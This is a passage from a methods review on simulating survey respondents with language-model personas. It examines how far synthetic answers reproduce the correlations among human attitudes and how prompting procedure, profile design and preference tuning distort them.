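Wang's study also found an error that could ruin a test of structure for reasons unrelated to opinion. The model ranked the countries roughly backwards on 11 of the 42 questions, and 10 of those were among the 13 questions on which a higher number means less of what the question asks about. For example, low numbers mean agreement that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, but the prompt gave only the range of numbers and did not say what the ends meant. The synthetic and real country averages on this question correlated at −0.82. In a follow-up with 22 questions, describing the ends of the scale in words removed the difference between questions with reversed scales and the others.

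If a model reads one question backwards, its correlations with the other questions change sign. A researcher could mistake this for a strange belief system rather than the result of a missing label. Pooling averages across all questions hides the error. The pooled correlation between synthetic and real country averages was 0.822, largely because questions with long scales have higher averages than questions with short ones.

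### Immigration and morality in Singapore

Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, measured the correlations among individual personas outside the United States and Europe. They used GPT-5.4 to simulate each of the 2,012 Singaporean participants in the World Values Survey thirty times. The profiles listed 14 facts, including age, religion, ethnicity and social class, but not party or ideology. Their "slow sampling" gave the model one question or a small block of questions per call, while "fast sampling" gave it the whole questionnaire at once.

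The standard deviation of the personas' answers was 24 per cent of the human figure in slow sampling and 23 per cent in fast sampling. On questions such as whether theft, bribery or terrorism can be justified, all 60,360 synthetic respondents in each sample gave the same answer. Homosexuality was the exception, with 70 per cent of the human spread in slow sampling. Lam and colleagues suggest that the model treated it as the country's only current moral controversy. The profile also included religion and age, which give the model a basis for varying its answers between personas.

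| | Eight questions on immigration | Nineteen questions on morality |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the human pattern, slow | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Agreement with the human pattern, fast | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Average error in strength, slow | −0.167 | +0.060 |
| Average error in strength, fast | −0.123 | +0.018 |

The strengths are differences in Cramér's V, the measure of association that Argyle and colleagues used. Among the personas, opinions about immigration were too weakly associated and opinions about morality slightly too strongly. Individual pairs could be much further off. For example, the association between approval of casual sex and approval of sex before marriage was 0.40 among Singaporeans and 0.88 among the fast personas.

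Even these figures overstate the model's match with the human data. Cramér's V is undefined when everyone gives the same answer, so the comparison covers only 78 of the 171 possible pairs of moral questions. It also has no sign, so a pair that the model connected in the wrong direction could count as a match. Lam and colleagues therefore added a test that places every answer option on a two-dimensional map, with options close together if the same respondents tend to choose them. They rotated and resized the synthetic map to fit the human one as closely as possible, then measured the remaining mismatch on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.47 for immigration and 0.76 for morality in fast sampling, and 0.61 and 0.74 in slow sampling. A resample of the human data scored 0.0004 or less.

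On morality, the average association was slightly lower in fast sampling than in slow sampling, although fast sampling might be expected to produce more constraint because the model can keep its later answers consistent with its earlier ones. The comparison is an imperfect test of this expectation because the slow procedure already presented the eight immigration questions together.

The profiles may explain the lack of excess constraint on immigration. The label "strong Republican" suggests an obvious answer to almost any political question, so it pulls many of an American persona's answers in the same direction. The Singaporean profiles contain no comparable cue for immigration. Such a cue would also explain the results for the Lithuanian personas, whose dislike of change closely followed a single rating in the profile. This explanation fits the results, but the surveys cannot confirm it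 because they also differ in model, language, country and subject.

### What a model can infer from one opinion

The studies so far ask a model to produce opinions from a description of a person. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, Ma and Powell instead gave GPT-4o a single opinion and asked it to predict another. Their human data came from 376 American adults who rated their agreement with 64 statements on subjects from climate policy to family life. For each ordered pair of statements, and each of the five possible answers to the first, they told GPT-4o that someone had given that answer and asked it to predict the same person's answer to the second, using 20,160 prompts in total.

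Across the 2,016 pairs of statements, the correlations in GPT-4o's predictions agreed with the human correlations at 0.80. This is strong evidence that the model has learned which attitudes go together in American society. Similar wording explains little of the agreement, which was still 0.77 among statements with little similarity in meaning.

Most of the predicted correlations were close to −1 or 1, far more extreme than the human ones, which ranged from −0.65 to 0.76. This should not be counted as another case of excess constraint, because GPT-4o ran at almost zero temperature and gave its best single guess. Suppose it predicts answers of 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4 to a second statement for people who answered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to the first. These guesses are cautious, since they never reach the ends of the scale, but they correlate with the first answers at 0.95. Real respondents' answers scatter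 around any such prediction, which lowers the human correlation. Best guesses lack this scatter, so even a weak connection between two attitudes can yield a correlation near 1.

Ma and Powell also had GPT-4o predict the answers of actual participants, which avoids the problem. Given a person's answers to the eight statements most similar to the target, GPT-4o chose the exact answer 45.2 per cent of the time, compared with 49.6 per cent for a statistical model trained on the human data and 29.4 per cent for chance. With eight dissimilar statements, GPT-4o reached 41.9 per cent and the statistical model 45.5 per cent. GPT-4o therefore used most of the information in the other answers, without having seen any of the survey's data.

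As in the mock interviews with GPT-3, using real answers makes the task easier than simulating a population from profiles, but the result narrows down what goes wrong in persona samples. A model that has learned that attitudes to guns and to the climate are related can still produce a population in which the relation is far too strong, because it also has to generate the people who don't fit the pattern.

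### Pattern and strength

The pattern of a set of correlations is which of them are high and which are low, and their strength is how high they are overall. Measures of agreement such as those in the World Values Survey studies capture only the pattern, as does the correlation component of the Lithuanian similarity score. The models have some success in reproducing the pattern. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė report that all 37 models in the first Lithuanian audit reproduced its broad order: questions from the same subscale correlated most, those from different subscales of one scale less, and those from different scales least.

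Synthetic responses match human ones less well on measures that combine the pattern and strength of correlations. Bang, Kim and Min gave each question its correct marginal distribution, then calculated the overall distance between the synthetic and human correlation tables.

| | Opinion-piece study | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Another human sample | 1.10 | 0.72 |
| Qwen personas | 2.19 | 1.47 |
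| Random answers with no true correlations | 2.58 | 1.74 |
| Gemma personas | 3.42 | 2.16 |

Gemma's personas exaggerated the correlations so much that they were further from the human correlations than answers drawn at random from the national frequencies, which have no correlation structure. Qwen's personas were closer than the random answers, but still about twice as far from the human data as another sample of people.

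The models inflate correlations unevenly, so a researcher with a little human data cannot recover the right values by dividing every correlation by the same number. In the opinion-piece study and the General Social Survey, correlations between questions on the same subject were between 1.2 and 2.4 times the human level, while those between questions on different subjects were inflated more. Suppose two questions about taxes correlate at 0.50 among people, and a tax question and an abortion question correlate at 0.10. If the model multiplies the first by 1.5 and the second by 3, they become 0.75 and 0.30. The order is still right, but the correlation across subjects has risen from a fifth of the one within a subject to two fifths. Uneven inflation of this kind produces the general outlook that Barrie and Cerina found in the leading dimension.

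The pattern of correlations is enough to judge which draft questions probably belong on the same scale, but estimating how many people hold a particular combination of views also requires the strength of those correlations. If the public divides equally on two issues, and the underlying opinions are normally distributed with correlation *r*, the share of people who take the conservative side on one and the liberal side on the other is arccos(*r*)/π. This share is 44 per cent at a correlation of 0.2. If personas triple the correlation to 0.6, it falls to 30 per cent, although the synthetic sample still splits evenly on both issues.

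## Controlled experiments on where the distortion comes from

Several things could make the connections between personas' opinions too strong or too weak. A model may infer too much from the profile, so that one label settles many answers. It may keep later answers consistent with earlier ones in the same prompt. It may also be affected by incidental features such as the wording of the instruction. The comparisons with national surveys varied all of these at once, so they cannot separate the causes, but experiments that change one feature at a time can. Part of the answer also follows from the procedure itself.

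### What separate requests rule out

Most researchers send each question, or a small block of questions, in a fresh request. Lam and colleagues found this practice in 66 of 75 preprints on silicon sampling, few of which gave a reason for it. Its effect on correlations follows from the law of total covariance, with the persona text P in place of the group:

Cov(Xᵢ,Xⱼ) = E[Cov(Xᵢ,Xⱼ | P)] + Cov(E[Xᵢ | P], E[Xⱼ | P]).

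If the model answers questions i and j in separate requests, the two answers are independent once P is fixed. The first term is then zero, which leaves

Cov(Xᵢ,Xⱼ) = Cov(mᵢ(P), mⱼ(P)),

where mᵢ(P) is the expected answer of persona P to question i. Among synthetic respondents with the same description, trust in parliament therefore cannot predict trust in the courts, as it usually does among real people who fit that description.

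The same reasoning limits how strong a correlation can be. If sᵢ is the share of the variance in answer i that comes from differences between persona texts, then

correlation of Xᵢ and Xⱼ = √(sᵢsⱼ) × correlation of mᵢ and mⱼ,

so the correlation cannot exceed √(sᵢsⱼ). In the data of Suchecki and Florès, a profile of 31 attributes predicts on average 19 per cent of the variance in real people's answers. A model that used those profiles exactly as well as they deserve, and answered each question separately, could produce correlations of only about 0.19 between typical questions, even where people's answers correlate at 0.5. To reach 0.5, the profile would have to determine at least half of the variance. Unless the profile accounts for everything that two opinions have in common, separate requests therefore force a choice between two errors: correlations that are too weak, or a profile that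 matters too much.

*Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) illustrates the first error without a language model. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 28.0 per cent of respondents had both credit-card debt and a car loan. Suppose a profile records only whether someone owns investments, and a simulator uses the exact rate of each debt among investors and non-investors. If it draws the two debts independently within each group, only 21.2 per cent of its simulated respondents will have both.

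Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B, on real answers to single questions, then used them to simulate teachers from countries outside the training data on scales of professional confidence. The models matched the marginal distributions closely, but the scales' reliability (Cronbach's alpha) differed from the human value by 0.77 for Qwen and 0.82 for Ministral. Since alpha cannot exceed 1, the simulated scales had an average alpha of at most 0.23 and 0.18. Versions that saw a respondent's earlier answers reduced the error to 0.08 and 0.11, but did somewhat worse on marginal distributions in 11 of 12 comparisons. These versions also differed from the first ones in other details of their training, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled, but independent answers would produce this kind of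 near-total loss of reliability.

### Profiles that determine too much

Prompted models that have not been fine-tuned more often make the second error. The clearest evidence comes from Suchecki and Florès, because they sent each question in a separate request. The models could not adjust their answers to fit earlier ones, so any excess correlation must come from how the models use the profile.

The *participation ratio* summarises the correlations between the 15 questions as an effective number of dimensions. It is the squared sum of the correlation matrix's eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. Here it can range from 1, if all answers correlate perfectly, to 15, if none correlate. It was 9.67 for people, 5.03 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini, which correspond to typical (root-mean-square) correlations of 0.20, 0.38 and 0.36.

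Suchecki and Florès used a *Shapley decomposition* to find which attributes were responsible. This method adds the attributes to a regression in many different orders and averages each one's contribution to the prediction.

| Share of the predictable variation | People | Gemini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 32% | 14% | 9% |
| Personal circumstances | 31% | 33% | 21% |
| Personal values | 37% | 53% | 70% |

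The models relied most on values whose wording resembles the question. In answers about personal responsibility for reducing climate change, the value "caring for nature" accounted for 25 per cent of the predictable variation among people, 54 per cent for Gemini and 62 per cent for GPT-5-mini. In answers about whether government should reduce income differences, belief in equal treatment accounted for 14 per cent among people, 48 per cent for Gemini and 67 per cent for GPT-5-mini. Among people, the strongest predictor in both cases was country, which is less obviously connected to the wording of these questions.

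Some values also influenced many answers, as a single rating did among the Lithuanian personas. "Understanding different people" was among GPT-5-mini's three strongest cues for at least seven of the 15 questions, including ones on trust, immigration, climate change and income differences.

A regression shows only that an attribute predicts the answers, so Suchecki and Florès also removed attributes from the prompt and found causal evidence that a few cues drive the answers. For each question, they withheld GPT-5-mini's three strongest cues from 1,000 personas, which eliminated about half of the variation the persona had explained. The remaining attributes made up for only 14 to 19 per cent of what the missing ones had contributed.

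Repeating the questions does not restore the missing individual differences. When Suchecki and Florès put the same questions to those personas three times, the variation between runs was only 12 per cent as large as the differences between real people that the profile does not explain. The answers resemble informed guesses about what someone with that profile would say. Their correlation with the estimated average answer of people with the same profile was 0.59 for Gemini and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.44 for real people's own answers. Their correlation with the answer of the particular person behind the profile was only 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini.

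The prompt may have encouraged this behaviour, because the list of 21 values came directly before the question. Suchecki and Florès did not vary the order. A profile without values offers fewer cues that nearly state the answer, and in the Lithuanian audit, changing a single demographic attribute shifted average scores by about as much as real groups differ. Interest in politics was an exception. The persona accounted for less variation than it does in human answers, and 89 per cent of GPT-5-mini's answers were "quite interested", compared with 33 per cent among people.

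A single stated opinion can have a similar effect. Wu and Xiao used Jev 1.14, a commercial decision model, to predict how American men view the abilities of men and women at work. Among men who said that traditional values describe them well, it predicted that 16 per cent would consider the two sexes similar, but 56 per cent did. Among the other men, it predicted 81 per cent, close to the actual 78. The model treated "traditional" almost as a statement about women at work. However, it understated the association between two opinions about the United States in 2050, which had an odds ratio of 7.5 in the survey and 2.6 in its predictions.

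### Questions that share a prompt

When the whole questionnaire is in one prompt, the model can base each answer on the ones before it, so the answers are no longer independent. In Singapore, this brought the pattern of correlations somewhat closer to the pattern in human answers, although the requests that were supposed to be separate already grouped some questions together.

*Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the two procedures on a South Korean survey in which people judged 18 true and 18 false claims about Covid-19. It scores each respondent's ability to tell true claims from false ones and correlates the score with twelve traits from the profile, such as age, education and open-mindedness.

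| | Traits with the right direction | Strength relative to people |
|---|---|---|
| One claim per prompt | 10 of 12 | 1.48 |
| All 36 claims in one prompt | 7 of 12 | 1.07 |
| One claim per prompt, with five real respondents as examples | 11 of 12 | 0.85 |
| All claims in one prompt, with the examples | 7 of 12 | 0.56 |

Separate prompts reproduced the direction of the relationships more often but, without examples, made them about 50% too strong. In a single prompt, the answers seem to have depended less on the profile. Without examples, the correlation between a persona's score and the matching person's score fell from 0.31 with separate prompts to 0.12 with a single prompt. This is compatible with the result from Singapore, because Choi and colleagues measured how answers relate to the profile, while Lam and colleagues measured how answers relate to each other. A shared prompt can strengthen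 the relationships between answers while weakening their relationship to the profile.

If a model uses its earlier answers, the order of the questions may matter. Suppose that a respondent's answer to question A is known and the model fills in B and C. If its probabilities describe a single population, both orders must give the same result:

P(b | a) × P(c | a, b) = P(c | a) × P(b | a, c).

Wu and Xiao tested this on three questions about race relations and three about household finances. For each set, they calculated the share of the simulated population that gave each combination of answers, then measured how much of the population would have to switch combinations to make the two results match. The figure was 11.9 per cent for race relations and 8.8 per cent for household finances.

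This disagreement differs from the order effects in human surveys. The requests gave the model earlier answers as facts about a person and asked for the probability of another answer, so the model's own predictions contradict each other. The disagreement also sets a minimum error, because two populations that differ by 11.9 per cent cannot both be within 5.9 per cent of the truth. The errors for race relations were much larger than this minimum, at 30.7 per cent in one order and 24.2 per cent in the other. Giving the model earlier answers did not help, since the error was 23.1 per cent when it predicted B and C separately.

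On household finances it reduced the error slightly, from 15.3 to 13.5 per cent. Even so, only 16.1 per cent of the simulated population had both credit-card debt and a car loan, compared with 28.0 per cent of the real population. Visible answers can therefore leave a relationship too weak as well as make it too strong. Wu and Xiao chose both sets of questions by hand and used one model, so the size of the effect for other questions or models is unknown.

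### Respondents that share a request

Some researchers save time by asking for several respondents at once, and published studies have requested as many as fifty in one completion. Each respondent's answers then become context for the next. Robinson (2026), in *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data*, tested the consequences. (This is a different Robinson from the sociologist who analysed the 1930 census.)

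The main experiment used 2,000 profiles from the European Social Survey, 100 from each of 20 countries. Every profile listed ten background characteristics, and every prompt included three real respondents as examples. Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.3-70B generated 19 numerical answers per person, on subjects such as trust, politics, well-being and income. The models received the same profiles in requests of either one or ten, and each version ran three times. Robinson calculated 171 correlations within countries and compared them with those of 19,896 other real respondents.

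| Source | Average strength of the correlations | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, one respondent per request | 0.360 | 0.183 |
| Qwen, ten per request | 0.459 | 0.278 |
| Llama, one per request | 0.355 | 0.187 |
| Llama, ten per request | 0.596 | 0.415 |
| Zero for every pair | 0 | 0.193 |
| Human reference sample | 0.193 | – |

Putting ten respondents in each request raised the error by 48 to 58 per cent for Qwen and by 114 to 127 per cent for Llama, depending on the run. The increase persisted at a lower temperature and when Robinson dropped an instruction to preserve individual variation. It also appeared in an American health survey. In American income and employment data, many ten-person requests produced invalid output, and the effect for Llama changed direction between runs.

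Putting several respondents in one request cannot fully explain the distortion, because the correlations were almost twice as strong as in the human data even with one respondent per request. Those correlations were hardly more accurate than guessing zero for every pair, whereas correlations from the real answers of the 2,000 people behind the profiles had an average error of 0.018.

The correlations in the ten-person samples were still in roughly the same order as in the human data, with a rank correlation of about 0.86 for both models. When Robinson multiplied all correlations in a sample by the single number that best fitted the human data, the error fell to about 0.10 whether the request held one respondent or ten. Putting ten respondents in one request therefore mainly strengthened the correlations and left their pattern largely intact.

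### Changing and hiding earlier answers

Robinson wrote the earlier answers in advance to show that they were responsible for the distortion. The model received ten profiles that differed only in their ID numbers, along with answers for the first nine people, and generated only the tenth person's answers. In one version of the health data, people with a higher body mass index spent more minutes sitting. In another, Robinson reversed the pairing of the same values, so that people with a higher body mass index sat less. Robinson did the same with trust in parliament and trust in the courts in a parallel experiment. Each value appeared equally often at each position in the list.

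| Correlation among the newly generated tenth respondents | After a positive pairing | After a negative pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, weight and sitting | 0.96 | −0.67 |
| Qwen, trust in parliament and courts | 0.99 | −0.65 |
| Llama, weight and sitting | 0.84 | −0.33 |
| Llama, trust in parliament and courts | 0.73 | 0.04 |

The profiles and the distribution of each variable were the same in both versions, so neither can explain the difference. The models continued whatever relationship they had just been given. It is unclear how they do this, since a model might extend each column of numbers separately without representing a correlation.

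A control condition in this experiment also provides evidence about the covariance within a profile. When Qwen could not use the nine earlier respondents, its answers on parliament and the courts still correlated at 0.61 across repeated runs with the same profile. Because the described person did not change between runs, the correlation must have arisen within the tenth respondent's answers, which the model wrote together. Requesting the two answers separately would have reduced it to zero. Llama's correlation was only 0.09, so a shared context can produce such a correlation but does not always do so.

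Robinson next had the models write the earlier respondents' answers themselves, then either showed or hid those answers. Hiding them brought the correlations closer to the human ones. In the health data, the average error for the tenth respondent fell from 0.367 to 0.197 for Qwen and from 0.577 to 0.300 for Llama. Even one visible predecessor increased Qwen's error, which for the second respondent was 0.324 when the first respondent's answers were shown and 0.213 when they were hidden. One person's answers cannot form a correlation, so the models' output can change without the models inferring a correlation from several predecessors.

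Hiding the history, however, made marginal distributions less accurate in every setting, by 8 to 11 per cent for Qwen in the health data. Earlier answers apparently help a model spread its respondents over the scale. Llama's pattern of correlations also became slightly less like the human one, so its improvement came mostly from weaker correlations overall.

Attempts to correct the ten-person data afterwards ran into the same conflict. Robinson adjusted the correlations in the ten-person data towards those in the one-person data and mapped the answers back to the original scales. This reduced the correlation error for both models in all three datasets, but made the marginal distributions worse every time. Multiplying all correlations by a single number achieved at least 93 per cent of the improvement, which suggests that the procedure mostly weakened the correlations.

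A variant kept every original value and changed only which respondent received it. This preserved the marginal distributions exactly and reduced the correlation error in 17 of 18 runs, but it did not consistently improve regressions on the data. In one case, the full correction raised the error in regression coefficients from 0.032 to 0.124. A lower correlation error therefore does not guarantee that an analysis will give the right result.

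### The wording of the task

Equivalent prompts should produce equivalent answers. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) measured how far this holds. They used five personas and wrote or collected five versions each of the persona's wording, the instruction, the question and the answer labels (such as 1 to 5 or A to E). They combined these in a crossed design, where every version of one component appears with every version of the others, giving 5⁵, or 3,125, prompts per question. They ran the prompts on 13 open models with up to 14 billion parameters, using two personality questionnaires.

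On the Big Five Inventory, a 44-question personality test, changing to an equivalent prompt moved a persona's answer distribution by an average of 0.50 to 1.05 points on the five-point scale, depending on the model. Instructions and answer labels usually mattered more than paraphrases of the persona or the question. Schwager and colleagues then divided the explained variation between the personas and the four components that should make no difference:

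artifact share = variation from the four components ÷ (variation from the four components + variation from the persona).

This share exceeded 50 per cent for many questions. It fell in larger models, but for some questions it stayed above 50 per cent even at 14 billion parameters.

The figure depends on which personas the researchers chose. Their five descriptions came from a general collection and may have contained little information about personality. A more varied set would have raised the persona's share. The 13 models are also much smaller than the leading ones. The experiment still establishes that the wording of the task can affect an answer about as much as the persona does.

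The instruction's wording affects response structure less directly. A study normally uses one instruction for all personas. If that instruction moves everyone's answer to a question by the same amount, it changes the question's intercept but not its correlations with other questions. The correlations change only if the wording affects some personas more than others. This probably happens, because much of the variation in the experiment came from combinations of components, but Schwager and colleagues did not measure correlations between questions.

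### When more attributes help and when they hurt

If models over-interpret profiles, a longer profile is not necessarily better. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tested every combination of the available attributes on five open models. The models had to predict how a person with those attributes would judge a text, for instance how toxic they would find it. When a profile helped at all, agreement with human judges was usually highest with one to three attributes. For Mistral-7B on toxicity, sexual orientation or gender identity combined with political affiliation raised the agreement coefficient from 0.276 to 0.323. For Llama on politeness, adding race lowered the coefficient from 0.349 to 0.252.

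The comparison is somewhat unfair to long profiles. Eight attributes give 92 combinations of one, two or three attributes but only one combination of all eight, so the best short profile is more likely to score well by luck. Judging texts also differs from reporting one's own attitudes.

In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler test on attitudes. They gave two small models 31 questions from the World Values Survey, with and without a profile listing eight attributes of a real American. Adding the profile did not clearly improve accuracy overall. Accuracy hardly changed on most questions, but it fell sharply on a few questions and for some small subgroups.

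Scores that compare answers one question at a time miss what a profile contributes to structure. Without a profile, every simulated respondent receives the same prompt, so answers collected in separate requests are uncorrelated. A profile could therefore be the only source of structure in the data even if it leaves the accuracy of each answer unchanged.

In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) propose that personas help most on questions that divide people, because on other questions the model's default answer is already close to the majority's. They also cite an earlier finding that three past opinions closely related to the question predicted a person's answer as well as a long profile with demographics, ideology and 16 randomly chosen opinions. Closely related opinions are useful for predicting individuals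 but risky for simulating a population, because they are the cues that Gemini and GPT-5-mini overused in the European data.

### What to fix before testing for invariance

An invariance test on synthetic data compares people's responses with responses that depend on both the language model and the procedure used to generate them. Each choice in the procedure can change a particular part of the factor model, so researchers have to make these choices in advance and report them.

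| Choice | What to report | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per request | How many, and whether the model sees its earlier answers | Covariance within a profile, and so the factors themselves |
| Order of questions | The order used, and results for at least one other | Correlations between questions |
| Respondents per request | How many, and in what order (one is safest for correlations) | Strength of correlations, marginal distributions |
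| Profile | The full text, and any attribute that nearly restates a question | Loadings, factor variances and correlations |
| Instruction and answer labels | The exact wording, and results for equivalent versions | Intercepts and thresholds |
| Temperature and model version | The settings, and the variation between repeated runs | Error variances |
| Invalid answers | How many, and the rule for excluding them | Which respondents enter the analysis |

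The temperature matters especially at the strict step. Suchecki and Florès ran Gemini at a temperature of zero, which leaves almost none of the random error found in people's answers. Unequal error variances would therefore partly reflect the researcher's choice of temperature.

Two easy checks help interpret a failed test. The first is to generate many respondents from one profile and correlate their answers, which directly estimates the covariance within that profile. If each respondent is generated in a separate request, this covariance should be zero apart from chance, and any other result points to an error in the procedure. The second is to run the invariance test between two synthetic samples that differ only in which of two equivalent instructions was used. If scalar invariance fails between them, a scalar failure against people may be due more to the instruction than to how the model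 represents the group.

In data from separate requests, latent factors can reflect only what the profiles contain, whereas factors in human data also reflect everything the profiles omit. Equal loadings would therefore mean that differences between profiles affect the synthetic answers in the same proportions as all differences between individuals affect the human answers. To test whether the model uses the profiles correctly, the researcher should also predict the human answers from the profile attributes and compare the covariances of those predictions with the synthetic covariances.

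## Comparisons of models before and after preference tuning

Developers usually start with a base model, train it on examples of good replies (supervised fine-tuning), and then apply preference tuning. Preference tuning can use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to earn high scores from a separate reward model, or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it on pairs of better and worse replies. Most of the personas described so far came from preference-tuned models. Their heavy reliance on a few cues in the profile may be a product of tuning, or it may already be present in the base model. Comparing the same model before and after tuning could show which. Researchers have published many such comparisons, but nearly all score one question at a time.

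### How rewards and sharpening affect two groups

Let π₀(x) be the base model's probability of giving answer x, and r(x) the reward for that answer. Training raises the average reward, while a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to the base model. The distribution that best balances the two is

π(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) ÷ Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, describe this standard result as a tilt of the base distribution towards answers that raters approve of. The smaller β is, the stronger the tilt. Actual training may stop short of this optimum.

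Tuning can also make a model more confident in whichever answer it already favoured. A simple way to represent this *sharpening* is to raise every probability to the same power and rescale the results to add up to 1. Using the fourth power, for example, has the same effect as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.25.

In an invented example, two groups of equal size agree with a statement at rates of 0.6 and 0.4. With β at 0.5, a reward of 1 for agreeing multiplies the odds of agreeing by e², or about 7.4, in both groups. Sharpening instead raises each group's odds of agreeing to the fourth power.

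| | Base model | After the reward | After sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A agrees | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.83–0.84 |
| Group B agrees | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| Average variance within groups | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Share of variance that lies between groups | 4% | 2% | 45% |

The reward makes the groups converge, while sharpening makes them polarise. Both reduce variety within each group. The reward raises the overall rate of agreement from 50 to 87 per cent, but sharpening leaves it at exactly 50 per cent, so checking the national average would not reveal the change after sharpening.

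The two effects also move correlations in opposite directions. Suppose two questions both have these rates and the model answers them in separate requests. The correlation between the answers then equals the share of variance between groups, so it is 0.04 for the base model, 0.02 after the reward and 0.45 after sharpening. We therefore cannot predict from a loss of diversity alone whether tuning makes opinions correlate too weakly or too strongly.

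A test of measurement invariance could distinguish the effect of a reward that is the same for all personas from the effect of sharpening. Suppose the log odds that a persona with latent attitude η agrees are a + bη. The shared reward adds r/β to a, which is uniform differential item functioning. Sharpening to the power k multiplies both a and b by k, so the answer follows the attitude more closely. If tuning sharpens every question equally, the change will look like a larger factor variance, because the latent factor has no natural unit.

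Real rewards may differ between personas. Raters may prefer a conservative persona to sound conservative, in which case the reward itself pushes the groups apart. A reward can also cause sharpening. If raters prefer replies that are already probable under the base model, so that r(x) = c × log π₀(x), the formula raises π₀(x) to the power 1 + c/β.

Averaging over raters causes another problem, which Shapira and colleagues discuss as "preference collapse". If 60 per cent of raters prefer reply A to reply B, the usual reward model scores A higher than B by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. After tuning at a β of 0.1, a base model that was indifferent between the two will choose A 98 per cent of the time. It would reproduce the 60–40 split only at a β of 1.

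### Single questions from opinion surveys

The earliest large comparison used models that are now obsolete. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 Pew Research Center questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They scored how closely each model's answer probabilities matched the distribution of answers among groups of Americans, with 1 as a perfect match. The score for very conservative Americans was 0.772 for OpenAI's base model davinci and 0.661 for text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned with human feedback. For liberals, the scores were 0.774 and 0.721. The tuned model matched every ideological group less closely than the base model did, and the difference was largest for conservatives.

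On most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99 per cent of its probability on a single option. Telling models which group to answer for usually brought their answers somewhat closer to that group's, but they still represented some groups better than others. AI21's tuned model stayed close to its base model, so the effect of tuning varied by developer. The companies had disclosed little about their training, so the models may have differed in more than tuning.

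Open models allow a cleaner comparison. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) compared base and tuned versions from the Llama, Gemma and GPT-3 families with survey answers from Japan, the United States and Germany. On these opinion questions, every base model was closer to the survey answers than its tuned version. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, the distance from American answers rose after tuning from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma. On a personality test, however, the distance for GPT-3 fell from 0.60 to 0.44. Sorensen and colleagues advise caution about that pair because they could not confirm how OpenAI had trained either model.

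A base model can score better than a tuned model in such a comparison even if it predicts public opinion poorly. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) gave base models a description of one of 22 American groups and measured the distance between predicted and real answers. The base version of Llama-2-7B had an average error of 0.173, compared with 0.178 for giving every option the same probability and 0.031 for a second sample of people. Shapira and colleagues cite the same study for the finding that tuned models did far worse than base models. Since the base model was barely better than equal probabilities, the tuned models' main fault was presumably that they assigned high probabilities to the wrong answers.

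Suh and colleagues then fine-tuned the base model on real answer distributions from 3,229 other survey questions. This reduced the error to 0.106, closing about 47 per cent of the gap between the base model and the second human sample. The error also fell for groups and survey organisations absent from the training data. Further training can therefore bring a model closer to human distributions when it is trained on them directly.

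Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions on SimBench, their collection of twenty datasets, and found more mixed effects of tuning. They sorted the questions by entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when all options are equally popular. Tuned models scored up to 40 points higher on questions where people largely agreed. This advantage shrank as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, equivalent to a split of roughly 76 to 24 on a yes-or-no question, and base models did better on questions more divided than that. The relationship is almost linear, with a correlation of −0.94, but it describes averages over bins of questions, and single questions probably scatter much more widely.

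Some of the base models' success on divided questions may come from the scoring. SimBench divides the error on each question by an average for the whole dataset. When people split almost evenly, a model that gives every option the same probability has a very small error and scores close to 100. So a weak base model that spreads its probability widely will do well on these questions, even if it has learned nothing about why people disagree.

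The comparison changes the method of answering as well as the training. Hu and colleagues read the base models' probabilities for each answer option, but asked the tuned models to estimate what percentage of the group would choose it. This was reasonable, since tuned models predicted much better when they stated percentages. A statistical analysis of the results attributes a gain of 6.46 points to a direct effect of tuning, probably better instruction-following, and a loss of 1.74 points to narrower distributions. The gain may partly reflect the switch to stated percentages.

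Even the best models failed on some datasets, including questionnaires on Machiavellianism and belief in conspiracies, where they often did worse than assigning equal probability to every answer. These failures are consistent with a reward that favours respectable answers. However, all of these models were tuned, so this result alone does not establish that tuning caused the failures.

None of these four studies measures covariance. Santurkar and colleagues come closest with a consistency score, the share of topics on which a model most resembles the same group as it does overall. The score was 0.56 for davinci and 0.58 for text-davinci-003, so tuning had little effect on it. But it describes one unprompted model across topics, which amounts to a single respondent, and correlations between answers can only be calculated across many respondents.

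### Predictions from a person's earlier answers

The structure of responses depends on how one answer changes the probability of another. Studies that give a model part of a person's record and ask it to predict the rest are therefore more informative about structure, even when they report no correlations.

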